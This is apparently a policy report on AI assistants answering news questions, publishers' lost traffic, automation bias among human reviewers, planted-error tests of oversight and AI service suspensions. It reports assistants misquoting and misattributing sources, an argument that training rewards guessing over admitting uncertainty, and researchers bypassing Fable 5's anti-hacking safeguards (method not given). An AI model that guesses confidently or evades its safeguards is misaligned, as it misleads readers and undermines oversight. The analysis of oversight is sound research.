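| Choosing pages | The page is unsuitable | Gemini used a satirical radio segment to answer a serious question about Elon Musk |
| Summarising | The meaning changes | Gemini said it would become illegal to buy disposable vapes, when the UK was banning their sale and supply |
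| Quoting | The words change | Perplexity rewrote a union leader's sentence but kept the quotation marks |
| Citing | The link does not support the claim | Gemini credited Radio France but linked to a video from *The Telegraph* |

Small error rates add up over this many steps. If each of the six steps goes right 95 per cent of the time, and errors are independent, about 26 per cent of answers will contain at least one error.

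Limiting the assistant to trusted articles removes only some of these errors. ChatEurope (2026), a project run by European news organisations, built a chatbot that answers questions about the EU using only its partners' articles, which also keeps out propaganda planted on the open web. It received almost 89,700 messages in its first 16 months. The team first used the fastest model available, but that model left out details from the articles, so they switched to a slower, more capable one. When a question didn't specify a period, the chatbot was more likely to draw on articles from the wrong period. Many users also wanted advice about their own situation, which news articles can't give.

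### How many people ask

The share of people who use AI chatbots for news in a given week rose from 7 per cent in 2025 to 10 per cent in 2026, according to *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), a chapter of the Reuters Institute's annual Digital News Report. In a second survey, in August and September, the institute questioned 18,921 people in nine countries. ECO's *Só 8% das pessoas usam IA para notícias* (2026) and Santamato's *El uso de la IA para acceder a las noticias está creciendo* (2026) report the results of that survey. Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, gives its own figure in *One in five Brits using AI to keep up with news* (2026).

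| What people did | Share | Where | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a chatbot for news in the past week | 10%, up from 7% in 2025 | Worldwide survey | Reuters Institute |
| Used generative AI for news in the past week | 9%, up from 6% in 2025 and 3% in 2024 | Six countries | ECO |
| The same | 12% | US | ECO |
| Used AI for news in the past month | 21% | UK | Ofcom |
| Used generative AI for any information in the past week | 38%, up from 24% in 2025 and 11% in 2024 | Six countries | Santamato |
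| Came across AI in a search engine in the past week | 57% | Nine countries | ECO |

Ofcom's figure is higher partly because it covers a month instead of a week. Growth also varies by country. The Digital News Report found no increase in the UK or the US, according to Press Gazette (2026), and the Reuters Institute attributes most of the global rise to parts of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and southern and eastern Europe.

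Only 1 per cent of people call AI their main source of news. Most of the others could still follow events without their assistant, so they do not yet depend on it. The last row of the table may matter more, because the people it counts did not set out to consult an AI system.

Good figures for health and government information are harder to find. The 38 per cent figure covers everything from recipes to tax rules. OpenAI claims that more than 40 million people worldwide ask ChatGPT about health every day. For government information, the evidence on which sources assistants use is better than the evidence on how many people ask.

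Searchable, a company that specialises in visibility in AI search, asked five AI products 20 questions about each of 100 UK towns and cities. Press Gazette's *AI answer engines bypass local news outlets going straight to official sources* (2026) reports that police websites appeared in 95.9 per cent of the answers about crime. On average, ChatGPT's searches returned 12.3 websites, of which it used four. Searchable has a commercial interest in publishers worrying about these findings. An official website is the best source for how to report a burglary, but somebody who asks whether the local police handle burglaries well may get an answer based on the police's own account.

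### How often the answers are wrong

The EBU and BBC study involved 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages. They put 30 questions that audiences had searched for, such as "Why did the US bomb Yemen?", to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. 271 journalists, who did not know which assistant had written which answer, graded 2,709 answers on accuracy, sourcing, context, whether they separated opinion from fact, and whether they wrongly attributed opinions to the broadcaster. An issue counted as significant if it could materially mislead a reader.

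They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers, though not always a factual error. The most common issue was poor sourcing (31 per cent), which includes giving no link at all. Significant problems with accuracy, including altered quotations, affected 20 per cent.

The counts in the study's appendix also show that one product had a large effect on the total:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Sourcing | Facts, leaving out quotations | Context |
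|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% | 14% | 13% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% | 18% | 23% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% | 20% | 10% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% | 16% | 10% |

Without Gemini, the overall figure would be about 34 per cent. Gemini did worst overall but made the fewest serious factual errors, so a reader who cares mostly about facts might rank the four assistants quite differently from a broadcaster that cares about being credited.

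The type of question mattered too. Leaving sourcing aside, journalists found significant issues in 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup, but in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, which had kept changing. The assistants refused only 17 of 3,113 questions. As an explanation, the EBU cites OpenAI researchers who argue that standard training and tests reward guessing. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer earns nothing, the same as "I don't know", a model scores higher by always guessing.

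The design has several limits:

- Every prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's material where possible. Few people type that, and it may have produced more false attributions than usual.
- Nobody graded ordinary articles or search results in the same way, so the study can't tell us whether people who ask an assistant end up worse informed than people who skim headlines.
- Journalists were grading how well the assistants had treated their own employers' work, and those employers want stricter rules for AI companies.
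- Many of the broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites and lifted the blocks for the test. Everyday answers may have had poorer material to draw on.

The assistants were also improving. Among answers graded by the BBC alone, the share with a significant issue fell from 51 per cent in December 2024 to 37 per cent about six months later. The first round used paid versions of three of the assistants and the second used free ones, so the real improvement may have been larger. But the second round had fewer questions about developing stories, which would have made it easier.

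The companies have said little in public about the study itself. Reuters asked them for comment, according to The News' *AI assistants distort news in nearly half their responses, EBU–BBC study finds*. The story quoted earlier statements in which OpenAI and Microsoft said they were working on invented answers, and Perplexity claimed 93.9 per cent factual accuracy for its "Deep Research" mode. That figure comes from a benchmark of short factual questions, which are more like the World Cup question than the earthquake one.

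This evidence is now old by the standards of the technology. ChatGPT's free version ran on GPT-4o at the time, and OpenAI replaced that model before the study came out. The EBU (2025) said it wanted to continue the research on a rolling basis, but it was still citing the same figures in July 2026, as Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) shows. *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports that a Polish readership research organisation repeated the test and presented similar results in January 2026. Today's assistants are probably better, but they may not have improved at news as fast as they have at mathematics, because news answers also depend on which pages the search finds.

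Users would struggle to check the answers themselves, since some of the journalists needed several hours to check a single one. Yet 72 per cent of people who use AI for news say they trust the answers they get, according to ECO. A public agency could run a small version of the test by asking each major assistant the 20 questions the agency hears most often every month and having its own staff mark the answers. The agency would then at least know what people have heard from assistants before they call.

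### Clicks that publishers lose

Publishers earn money from advertising and subscriptions when people visit their sites, and an assistant that answers a reader's question removes one reason to visit. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. Google showed an AI summary for 18 per cent of their searches. These users clicked an ordinary result in 8 per cent of searches with a summary and 15 per cent of those without one.

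For 1,000 searches, that gives:

180 × 8% + 820 × 15% = 14.4 + 123 ≈ 137 clicks

If no search had shown a summary and people had clicked at the 15 per cent rate, there would have been 150 clicks, a difference of about 8 per cent. To redo the calculation, we need the current share of searches that show a summary, which only Google knows exactly. Markowska cites expert estimates of about 20 per cent on average and almost 50 per cent for some subjects.

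| Searches with a summary | Clicks per 1,000 searches | Change from 150 |
|---|---|---|
| 18% | 137 | −8% |
| 20% | 136 | −9% |
| 50% | 115 | −23% |
| 100% | 80 | −47% |

These differences don't isolate the effect of summaries, because Google shows summaries only for some kinds of question, and those may be the questions that never required a click. Suppose the searches with summaries would have had a click rate of only 10 per cent without them. Then 1,000 searches without any summaries would have produced 141 clicks, and the summaries would have reduced clicks to publishers by fewer than 4 instead of 13. Researchers could settle this with a browser extension that hides summaries from randomly chosen users.

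The Reuters Institute notes that Google turns off its AI summaries for some searches about breaking news and shows original articles instead, but keeps the summaries for background questions. A site that mostly publishes explainers is therefore at greater risk of losing readers to the summaries than one that mostly breaks stories.

Yet publishers have lost far more traffic than this calculation predicts. Visits from Google search fell by a third in 2025, according to figures from the analytics company Chartbeat cited by Press Gazette. At Pew's click rates, AI summaries would have to appear on 71 per cent of searches to cause a fall that large. Either summaries are more common or deter more clicks than these figures suggest, or something else is also reducing visits, such as changes to Google's ranking. Some people also now ask a chatbot instead of searching, which a comparison of search pages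 can't detect.

In 27 countries, 4 per cent of people say they always or often click through from a chatbot to the original news, compared with 19 per cent from search engines. But only 9 per cent of people in those countries use chatbots for news, so the 4 per cent is almost half of those users. In South Korea, 56 per cent of chatbot news users say they click through, a higher share than for search, according to SBS's *한국인 7명 중 1명 AI로 뉴스 본다…1년 새 2배 급증* (2026). These figures are all self-reported. In Pew's browsing data, which recorded actual behaviour, people clicked a link inside Google's summary about once in 100 visits.

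Visits from AI tools to large news sites grew by 770 per cent in the year to June 2025, but growth from a small base may replace few of the visits lost from search. For example, a site with 400,000 monthly visits from search and 2,000 from AI tools would lose about 133,000 visits if search traffic fell by a third. Growth of 770 per cent in its AI visits would add 15,400, about a ninth of the loss.

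### Newsrooms that rely on AI too

Some publishers are responding to lower income by using AI to produce the news. McClatchy, which owns the *Miami Herald* and other local American papers, cut staff in 2026 and then told employees its business model was no longer sustainable, citing lower web traffic and fewer subscribers. It now plans an "AI-native operating model", according to Pew Research Center's *McClatchy turns to AI after local newspaper layoffs*.

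This makes the dependence circular. Assistants need reporters to find out what happened, but may reduce the income that pays those reporters. A newsroom with fewer reporters then relies more on language models, which can't attend a trial or persuade an official to talk. Some of the model-written articles will be among the pages that assistants search, so an assistant could repeat an invented detail and cite a newspaper as the source.

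For *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed*, Jenna Russell and colleagues (2025) ran detection software on 186,000 articles that 1,500 US newspapers had published online in summer 2025. The software classified about 9 per cent as partly or fully AI-generated. Detectors make mistakes, but wrongly flagging 1 per cent of human-written articles would account for only about 1 of those 9 percentage points. The estimate is more than a year old and doesn't show whether editors checked the AI-generated text.

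Readers seldom find out that a news article was written with AI. Russell and colleagues checked 100 of the flagged articles by hand, and only five disclosed the use of AI. *AI is becoming an information gateway* (Simon, 2026) reports that 24 per cent of people in the nine-country survey had seen a label for AI-made content in the past week. Publishers have a reason not to disclose AI use, since only 12 per cent of people are comfortable with news made entirely by AI. An EU transparency rule for AI-generated text on matters of public interest took effect on 2 August 2026 (Media and Journalism Research Center, *AI Transparency in European News Media*, 2026). It exempts text that a person has reviewed and for which somebody holds editorial responsibility, so most newspapers will be able to avoid a label.

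The main counter-argument to the gloomier forecasts is that AI companies that need reporting can pay to license it. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2025 that Amazon pays *The New York Times* $20 million to $25 million a year, which is close to 1 per cent of the *Times*'s revenue. In November 2026 Apple announced that more than 20 news organisations, including the Associated Press and the BBC, would supply its assistant Siri, according to Pew Research Center's *How Americans followed the 2026 midterm results* (2026), which does not mention whether Apple pays them.

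Deals like these help large organisations most, because an AI company gains more from one contract with a news agency than from hundreds with weekly papers. They also do not restore the direct contact with readers that brings in subscriptions. The right strategy may depend on how many subscribers a publisher already has. Tomas Bella helps run the Slovak newspaper Dennik N and the Brussels news site EUobserver. He told a journalism festival that Dennik N, which has a strong subscriber base, blocks AI companies' crawlers as far as it can, while EUobserver tries to appear in AI answers to become better known (*Türkiye'de haber için yapay zeka sohbet robotu kullananların oranı yüzde 14'e çıktı*, 2026).

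If a town's only newspaper closes, an assistant can still answer questions about the council from the council's own website. A journalist who checked the answer against published sources might find it accurate and properly cited. But if the council left something off its website, there may no longer be anyone whose job is to find it.

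## Testing whether human reviewers catch errors

Institutions usually answer worries about an AI system by saying that a person makes the final decision. This assumes that the person would catch the system's errors, and an institution can test whether they would.

### What a reviewer needs

Suppose the benefits office's system recommends refusing a claim, and a caseworker has to approve the refusal. The caseworker needs enough time to read the file, and information from outside the system, because a summary by the same software could leave out the one payslip that proves the claimant is eligible. They must also know the rules well enough to recognise a bad refusal, and have the authority to reverse it. Disagreeing with the system must not be harder or riskier for them than agreeing with it.

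An office can fail to meet that last condition without meaning to. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026) discusses Avola, a Dutch decision-support tool that appears to be rule-based automation. The official register stresses that caseworkers have the final say. A participant from a civil society organisation pointed out that the register could not show their working conditions. Caseworkers might be short of time, and they might have to write a report to justify departing from the tool's advice. The study raises this as a possibility but did not measure how often it happens.

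If disagreeing with the software takes extra work, reviewers could correct far fewer of its errors. A caseworker with 40 cases in an eight-hour day has 12 minutes for each. If every disagreement requires a 30-minute report, disagreeing eight times adds four hours of work. Caseworkers might then start agreeing with the software even if they didn't particularly trust it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions and corrected fewer mistakes when correcting them took more effort.

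Reviewers may also agree with an AI system to avoid blame. Allan Tucker, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), notes that an expert who overrules the system and turns out to be wrong will have to defend that choice.

### Experiments with wrong advice

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output even when evidence available to them contradicts it. Researchers measure it by deliberately giving people some wrong advice.

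*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the medical experiments. In a 2023 experiment, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms, each with a suggested category that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the product. Of the other 40, 12 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct readings when the suggestion was right | Correct readings when it was wrong |
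|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of the cases with wrong suggestions wrong. The experiment can't show how often this happens in clinics, because the researchers invented the suggestions, made 30 per cent of them wrong and used readings that affected no patient. An older meta-analysis, cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found a milder effect, with wrong advice from clinical software making an incorrect judgement 26 per cent more likely.

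An AI's failure to flag a problem can be as harmful as a wrong suggestion. In an eye-tracking study that Sánchez describes, ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. On cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity was 71 per cent without the AI and 39 per cent with it. A hospital that tests only how its staff handle false alarms would not detect this drop.

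Training people to evaluate AI output may not be enough to make them catch its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial in Pakistan with 44 physicians who had all taken a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult suggestions from ChatGPT, which about 70 per cent did, according to NEJM Clinician. The researchers put serious errors into three of the six suggestions offered to half of the physicians. That group's reasoning scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the others. Since every participant had taken the course, the trial does not show whether untrained physicians would have done worse.

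Warnings look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 physicians with AI training worked on six cases with suggestions from a newer model, which again contained errors in three cases. Some physicians also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic light for each case, based on ratings by three language models from different families. Those who saw these warnings scored 7.6 percentage points higher than those who did not, although the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 1.4 to 13.9. However, the light could stay green if all three models made the same mistake.

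The evidence from public administration is thinner. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which participants read the files of people awaiting trial, with or without an algorithm's risk score. In some conditions, the score widened the racial disparity in participants' decisions because they anchored on it.

It is hard to know how far such results apply to officials. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found automation bias in nine studies and none in four. Several of the nine used online workers who were paid by the task and had no stake in the answer. In all four studies that found no bias, and in three that found much weaker signs of it, experts did something close to their real work. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) found a similar pattern when it compared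 cadets at the US military academy with the general public. Participants made an identification and then saw advice. The public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice at a rate of 9.0 per cent, compared with 3.9 per cent for cadets. The radiologists in the mammography experiment fit this pattern less well, so an office has to test its experts rather than assume they are immune.

### When people and AI do better together

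A human reviewer helps if the reviewer and the system together do better than the system alone. Together they outperform both the reviewer alone and the system alone only under fairly specific conditions.

Many medical trials leave out half of this comparison because they have no AI-only group. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 44.7 per cent of examinations with AI and 36.7 per cent without. These trials had no AI-only group because the AI can't perform a colonoscopy. The Swedish mammography trial didn't have one either.

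A 2018 study by David Steiner and colleagues compared pathologists alone, an algorithm alone, and the two together. Six pathologists looked for breast cancer that had spread to lymph nodes, and with the algorithm's help they were more accurate than either the pathologists or the algorithm alone. But when Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 106 experiments in 2024, they found that, on average, people with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to beat both when the people were better than the AI to begin with, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

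In a trial of GPT-4, now a very old model, physicians using the model did worse than the model alone. Fifty physicians worked through difficult written cases. Those with GPT-4 had a median score of 76 per cent and those without it 74 per cent, while GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a later trial in which physicians did gain modestly from the same model.

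Sánchez suggests a plausible reason for the difference between tasks. When software draws a box around a suspected growth, a doctor can check it by looking at that spot, but checking a diagnosis written in fluent prose takes about as much reasoning as making one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly. If it is right, benefits offices should expect better results from software that points to a missing payslip than from software that writes a recommendation.

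### Whether doctors lose the skill

A reviewer who can catch errors today may become worse at it after years of working with the system. This is called deskilling, and the best-known evidence for it comes from Poland.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four centres that began using AI in late 2021, but only on some days. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The study compared only examinations done without AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 22.4 per cent of 648 in the three months after. The fall of 6 percentage points has a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5.

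The main objection is that the study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists. Their examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, including those done with AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks the heavier workload could have lowered detection. The later patients were also slightly younger, although the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Zhou adds that the study did not record how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel.

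The paper's results for days with AI support some of this doubt. The doctors found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of examinations on those days, which is lower than their rate before they had AI. The difference could be due to chance. But if detection fell both with and without AI, a change in patients or workload may be part of the explanation. The number of advanced adenomas per examination, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed.

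A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres:

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
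| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors benefited while they had the AI, and neither group did significantly worse once it was gone. But the trial was too small to rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent, nearly as large as the Polish one.

The two studies also measured different things, because the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect may be temporary. Osmani doubts that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead. A hospital could presumably restore habits more easily than skill. Neither study followed people who had never done the job without AI.

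### Planting errors

An institution can find out how its own reviewers perform in five steps.

1. Record the reviewer's judgement on a sample of cases before showing the system's output. *Stuck on Suggestions* describes the usual measure of automation bias, which is how often a wrong output overturns a judgement that was right at first. Doing this for every case would cancel most of the time the system saves, so a sample has to do.

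2. Plant errors. The office takes closed cases with well-established answers, attaches a wrong output and mixes them into the normal queue. Some should be wrong suggestions and some should be missing warnings. They should resemble mistakes the system really makes, and be rare enough that reviewers don't become unusually alert. Reviewers should know that tests happen, but not which cases are tests. Nobody should act on the result of a planted case.

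3. Measure the catch rate, the share of planted errors that reviewers correct. This should come from cases that reviewers see in the ordinary way, since people who have just written down their own answer may defend it more firmly. The office should also count how often reviewers overrule outputs that were right.

4. Compare with unaided work. Other reviewers, or the same ones some months later, decide the planted cases with no output at all. If they get 70 per cent right unaided but catch only 40 per cent of the errors when the output is on the screen, the system is making them worse on exactly the cases where the office needs them.

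5. Repeat the test, perhaps every quarter, with new cases of similar difficulty. A falling unaided score suggests deskilling. If only the catch rate falls, reviewers are probably deferring more.

Suppose the system errs on 500 of 10,000 cases, and reviewers catch 40 of 100 planted errors. If they catch real errors at the same rate, they correct about 200 and let about 300 pass. The uncertainty comes from having planted only 100:

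standard error = √(0.4 × 0.6 / 100) ≈ 0.049

The 95 per cent range for the catch rate is therefore about 30 to 50 per cent, which means that roughly 250 to 350 errors get past the reviewers. The office would have to plant about 400 errors to halve the width of that range.

This assumes the office knows that the system makes 500 errors. In practice it would have to estimate that number too, by having experts decide a random sample of cases again. If they found 20 errors in 400 cases, the best estimate would still be 500 in 10,000, but the range for errors that get past review would widen to about 160 to 440.

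Reviewers can also introduce errors. Suppose they wrongly overrule 2 per cent of the 9,500 cases the system got right, or 190. They then correct 200 decisions and spoil 190, which hardly justifies their salaries unless the errors they corrected were much more serious than the ones they introduced.

Reviewers' first answers, given before they see the AI's output, help explain a poor catch rate. If reviewers first got 80 of 100 cases right, then changed 40 of those answers after seeing the AI's wrong output, they know the work but defer to the AI too easily. Warnings or a simpler way to disagree might help. If they first got only 42 right and changed two, the catch rate is the same, but they need better training or information.

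### Why the override rate is not enough

Most institutions with a case-management system could easily count how often staff overrule it. The number is cheap, but it mixes three unknowns:

override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × share of correct outputs overruled

Even if we assume that nobody overrules a correct output, very different offices can report the same 2 per cent:

| System's error rate | Catch rate | Override rate | Errors that pass in 10,000 cases |
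|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 2% | 0 |
| 5% | 40% | 2% | 300 |
| 10% | 20% | 2% | 800 |

Sánchez lists other innocent reasons for an override rate near zero, such as simple cases or a well-chosen alert threshold, and a more worrying one, a workflow that gives staff no chance to disagree. A high rate is ambiguous too, because people who are tired of alerts may dismiss them without looking. A sudden change in the rate is still worth investigating. If it halves in the month after a new reporting requirement, the office can start by examining that requirement.

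### Rules that require a human

Many laws and policies require human review without requiring evidence that it works. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examined 41 such documents, 23 of them passed or proposed laws. He argues that most research suggests people cannot reliably do the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies therefore make it easier for governments to adopt faulty algorithms, because having a reviewer reassures people and lets agencies and suppliers blame the reviewer.

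EU data protection law limits fully automated decisions, but an agency can try to escape those limits by adding a person who approves whatever the system proposes. The SCHUFA ruling on credit scores closed part of this loophole. Human reviewers can also have too little information to judge a case. In the Dutch benefits affair, they never learned why the model had flagged a family.

Green's first claim is probably too strong as a general rule. Much of the evidence comes from artificial tasks, and the later studies of experts are more encouraging. Catching 40 per cent of errors is also better than catching none, if the office would otherwise use the system without a reviewer. But his second claim is only that policies assume, without checking, that reviewers are effective, and that would hold even if some reviewers were excellent.

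He proposes that before using an algorithm, an agency should justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned oversight works, and then obtain public review and approval. He does not want to abolish human review or ban algorithms. The process would be slow, and delay does harm where existing decisions are poor. Amsterdam, for example, found bias in its manual screening when it measured it. A planted-error test during a pilot could supply much of the evidence he asks for.

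The EU's AI Act, which became law after Green wrote, addresses several of the conditions reviewers need. Its high-risk category includes systems that assess people's creditworthiness, except those used to detect fraud, and systems public authorities use to decide eligibility for essential benefits. Under Article 14, developers must build these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Under Article 26, the bank or agency using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

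Those duties do not apply yet. An amending law that entered into force on 27 July postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for access to essential services, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains. For AI built into regulated products, including most AI medical devices, they start on 2 August 2028. Some systems already on the market will also have a grace period.

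Even then, neither article sets a minimum catch rate or explicitly requires anyone to measure one. But Article 14 requires the oversight to be effective, and a regulator could reasonably ask a bank for evidence that it is. A bank that ran a planted-error test every quarter in 2027 would have at least three sets of results by the time the duties begin.

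## When an AI system becomes unavailable, and how to prepare

Even good reviewers can't help when an AI system becomes unavailable, because they have no output to review. The office then needs another way to do the work and may have very little time to arrange one. In 2026 the US government twice ordered people to stop using Anthropic's models. One order took effect within hours, and the other allowed 180 days.

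### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on Tuesday 9 June 2026. It also gave a small group of cybersecurity partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. At 5:21pm Eastern time that Friday, Anthropic received an export control directive barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the US and Anthropic's own foreign employees. A US official confirmed that the order came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The New Statesman (2026) reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond. Anthropic announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it would disable both models for every customer.

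The order covered only foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so everyone lost access, including Americans and customers who had done nothing wrong. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the government acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had found a way around the model's safeguards against hacking. Anthropic replied that several weaker models could find the same software flaws.

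The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to Anthropic's own services on 1 July. Customers who used it through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud had to wait longer. The Commerce Department reserved the right to reimpose the controls, according to Cyber Security News (2026).

In the meantime, customers could use all of Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, or a model from another company. TechRepublic's *Anthropic’s Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of ‘sovereign AI’ Strategies* points out that firms that had started building Fable 5 into their work probably had to go back to earlier models. The British MP Al Carns said that hospitals had suddenly lost access, but *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) gives no example of a hospital that had to postpone care.

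This was a mild test, since hardly anyone would have dismantled a working process for a model that was three days old. The same order a year later could do far more damage, because by then offices might have given Fable 5 work that older models did badly and let the people who used to do it leave.

### What the UK government means by sovereignty

The suspension prompted politicians in several countries to call for "sovereign AI", which their own country would control. Four days after the order, a UK government minister told the House of Lords that sovereignty is not just about controlling AI models but about "building leverage over key parts of the value chain" (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain would supply technologies that other countries cannot do without, particularly AI hardware, on which the government plans to spend £1.1 billion. Lord Tarassenko, who advises the Alan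 Turing Institute, wanted the government to pay for a British model instead, which he thought would cost millions of pounds rather than billions of dollars.

A committee of MPs later criticised the government's approach. The committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, warned that leverage may not be enough and that partners could cut off Britain's access on a whim, according to Computer Weekly's *US Anthropic restrictions dent UK tech sovereignty ambition*. Leverage might deter a foreign government from deliberately targeting Britain, but the June order applied to foreigners everywhere. It also took effect too quickly for anyone to bargain, so a hospital can't treat leverage as a fallback.

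Ciaran Martin, a former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, took some encouragement from the episode, because the US could not cut off foreigners without cutting off Americans as well. Fakti.bg's *UK Urgently Assesses Economic Impact of Potential Loss of Access*, which relays a *Financial Times* report, also reports his warning that the US could use access to AI as leverage. The protection he described could end if AI companies start checking nationality, because the next order could then affect foreigners alone.

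### Removing Claude from the Pentagon

The Pentagon had much longer to prepare. After a dispute with Anthropic over who may limit a model's use, it designated the company a supply chain risk on 5 March 2026. A memo dated 6 March gave commanders 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems, and contractors had the same deadline for their defence work. At the time, Anthropic was the only AI company with models on the Pentagon's classified systems, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. The military mainly used Claude to search and summarise large numbers of intelligence reports.

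Only the department's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, could grant an exemption. The work had to be mission-critical, directly support national security operations and have "no viable alternative", and applicants had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. The rule about alternatives is close to Shelby's definition of an irreducible dependency. Any institution can apply it in a paper exercise by asking each team whether it would need an exemption if it had to stop using a particular model, and asking those that say yes what alternatives they have already tried.

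The 180 days, counted from the date of the memo, ended on 2 September. On 10 September Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90 per cent of the move was complete and the rest would follow by the end of the month. He also said that all the work on Maven, a military intelligence and targeting system built by Palantir, had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*).

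The BBC's sources, however, said Claude was still in Maven in late September. Both accounts could be true if Palantir had switched Maven's main functions to other models but left Claude running somewhere in the system. Otherwise one is wrong, and outsiders cannot check which because the system is classified. In an ordinary office, an assessor could settle the question by checking when any program last sent a request to the old model.

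It is also unclear whether Michael's 90 per cent refers to systems, users or the volume of work, and the remaining 10 per cent may well be the hardest to move.

Anthropic sued, but by 25 September it had lost its fight against the designation (Croxton, 2026, *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*). Any team that had delayed the move in hope of a favourable ruling would have wasted most of its six months.

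Michael said the Pentagon had made a mistake by being "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of its dispute with Anthropic. He also said Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT better than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. He had an obvious interest in calling the move a success, but it's quite plausible that some of the replacements were better. Claude had been on those systems for some time, and its competitors had improved.

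### Outages that nobody ordered

Most interruptions are technical faults, and many start in the infrastructure that the AI system runs on. On 20 October 2025 a fault at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in Virginia disrupted banks, government websites and apps in many countries for about 15 hours. Two automatic processes that maintained the internet address of a database service had interfered with each other and left the address blank, so other programs could not find the database. The AI search company Perplexity also went offline, although its models had no fault.

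The faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed Windows computers. The best measurement of its effect on US hospitals comes from researchers at the University of California San Diego, who were already scanning hospital networks from outside and published their results in *JAMA Network Open* in 2025. They detected failures at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 per cent. Of the 1,098 services that failed, 239 directly supported patient care, for example by providing access to health records. Most services came back within six hours. The researchers could not tell whether any patients were harmed, and they did not confirm that every affected hospital used CrowdStrike, so some failures may have had other causes.

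In September 2026, users reported losing access to several AI assistants at the same time. Such reports are weak evidence of a shared fault, because when one assistant stops working, its users may switch to the others and overload them. Either way, an office that planned to switch to another assistant could find that one unavailable too.

Officials blamed faulty updates and patching for further failures in November 2026, and said AI agents had not caused them. AI could have contributed indirectly by finding more flaws that needed patches, but nobody has shown that it did.

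An institution needs to know which layer has failed, because a fallback that works for one can be useless for another:

| What stops | Example | What may still work | What would not help |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | Fable 5, June 2026 | The supplier's other models | Waiting for a repair, since nothing is broken |
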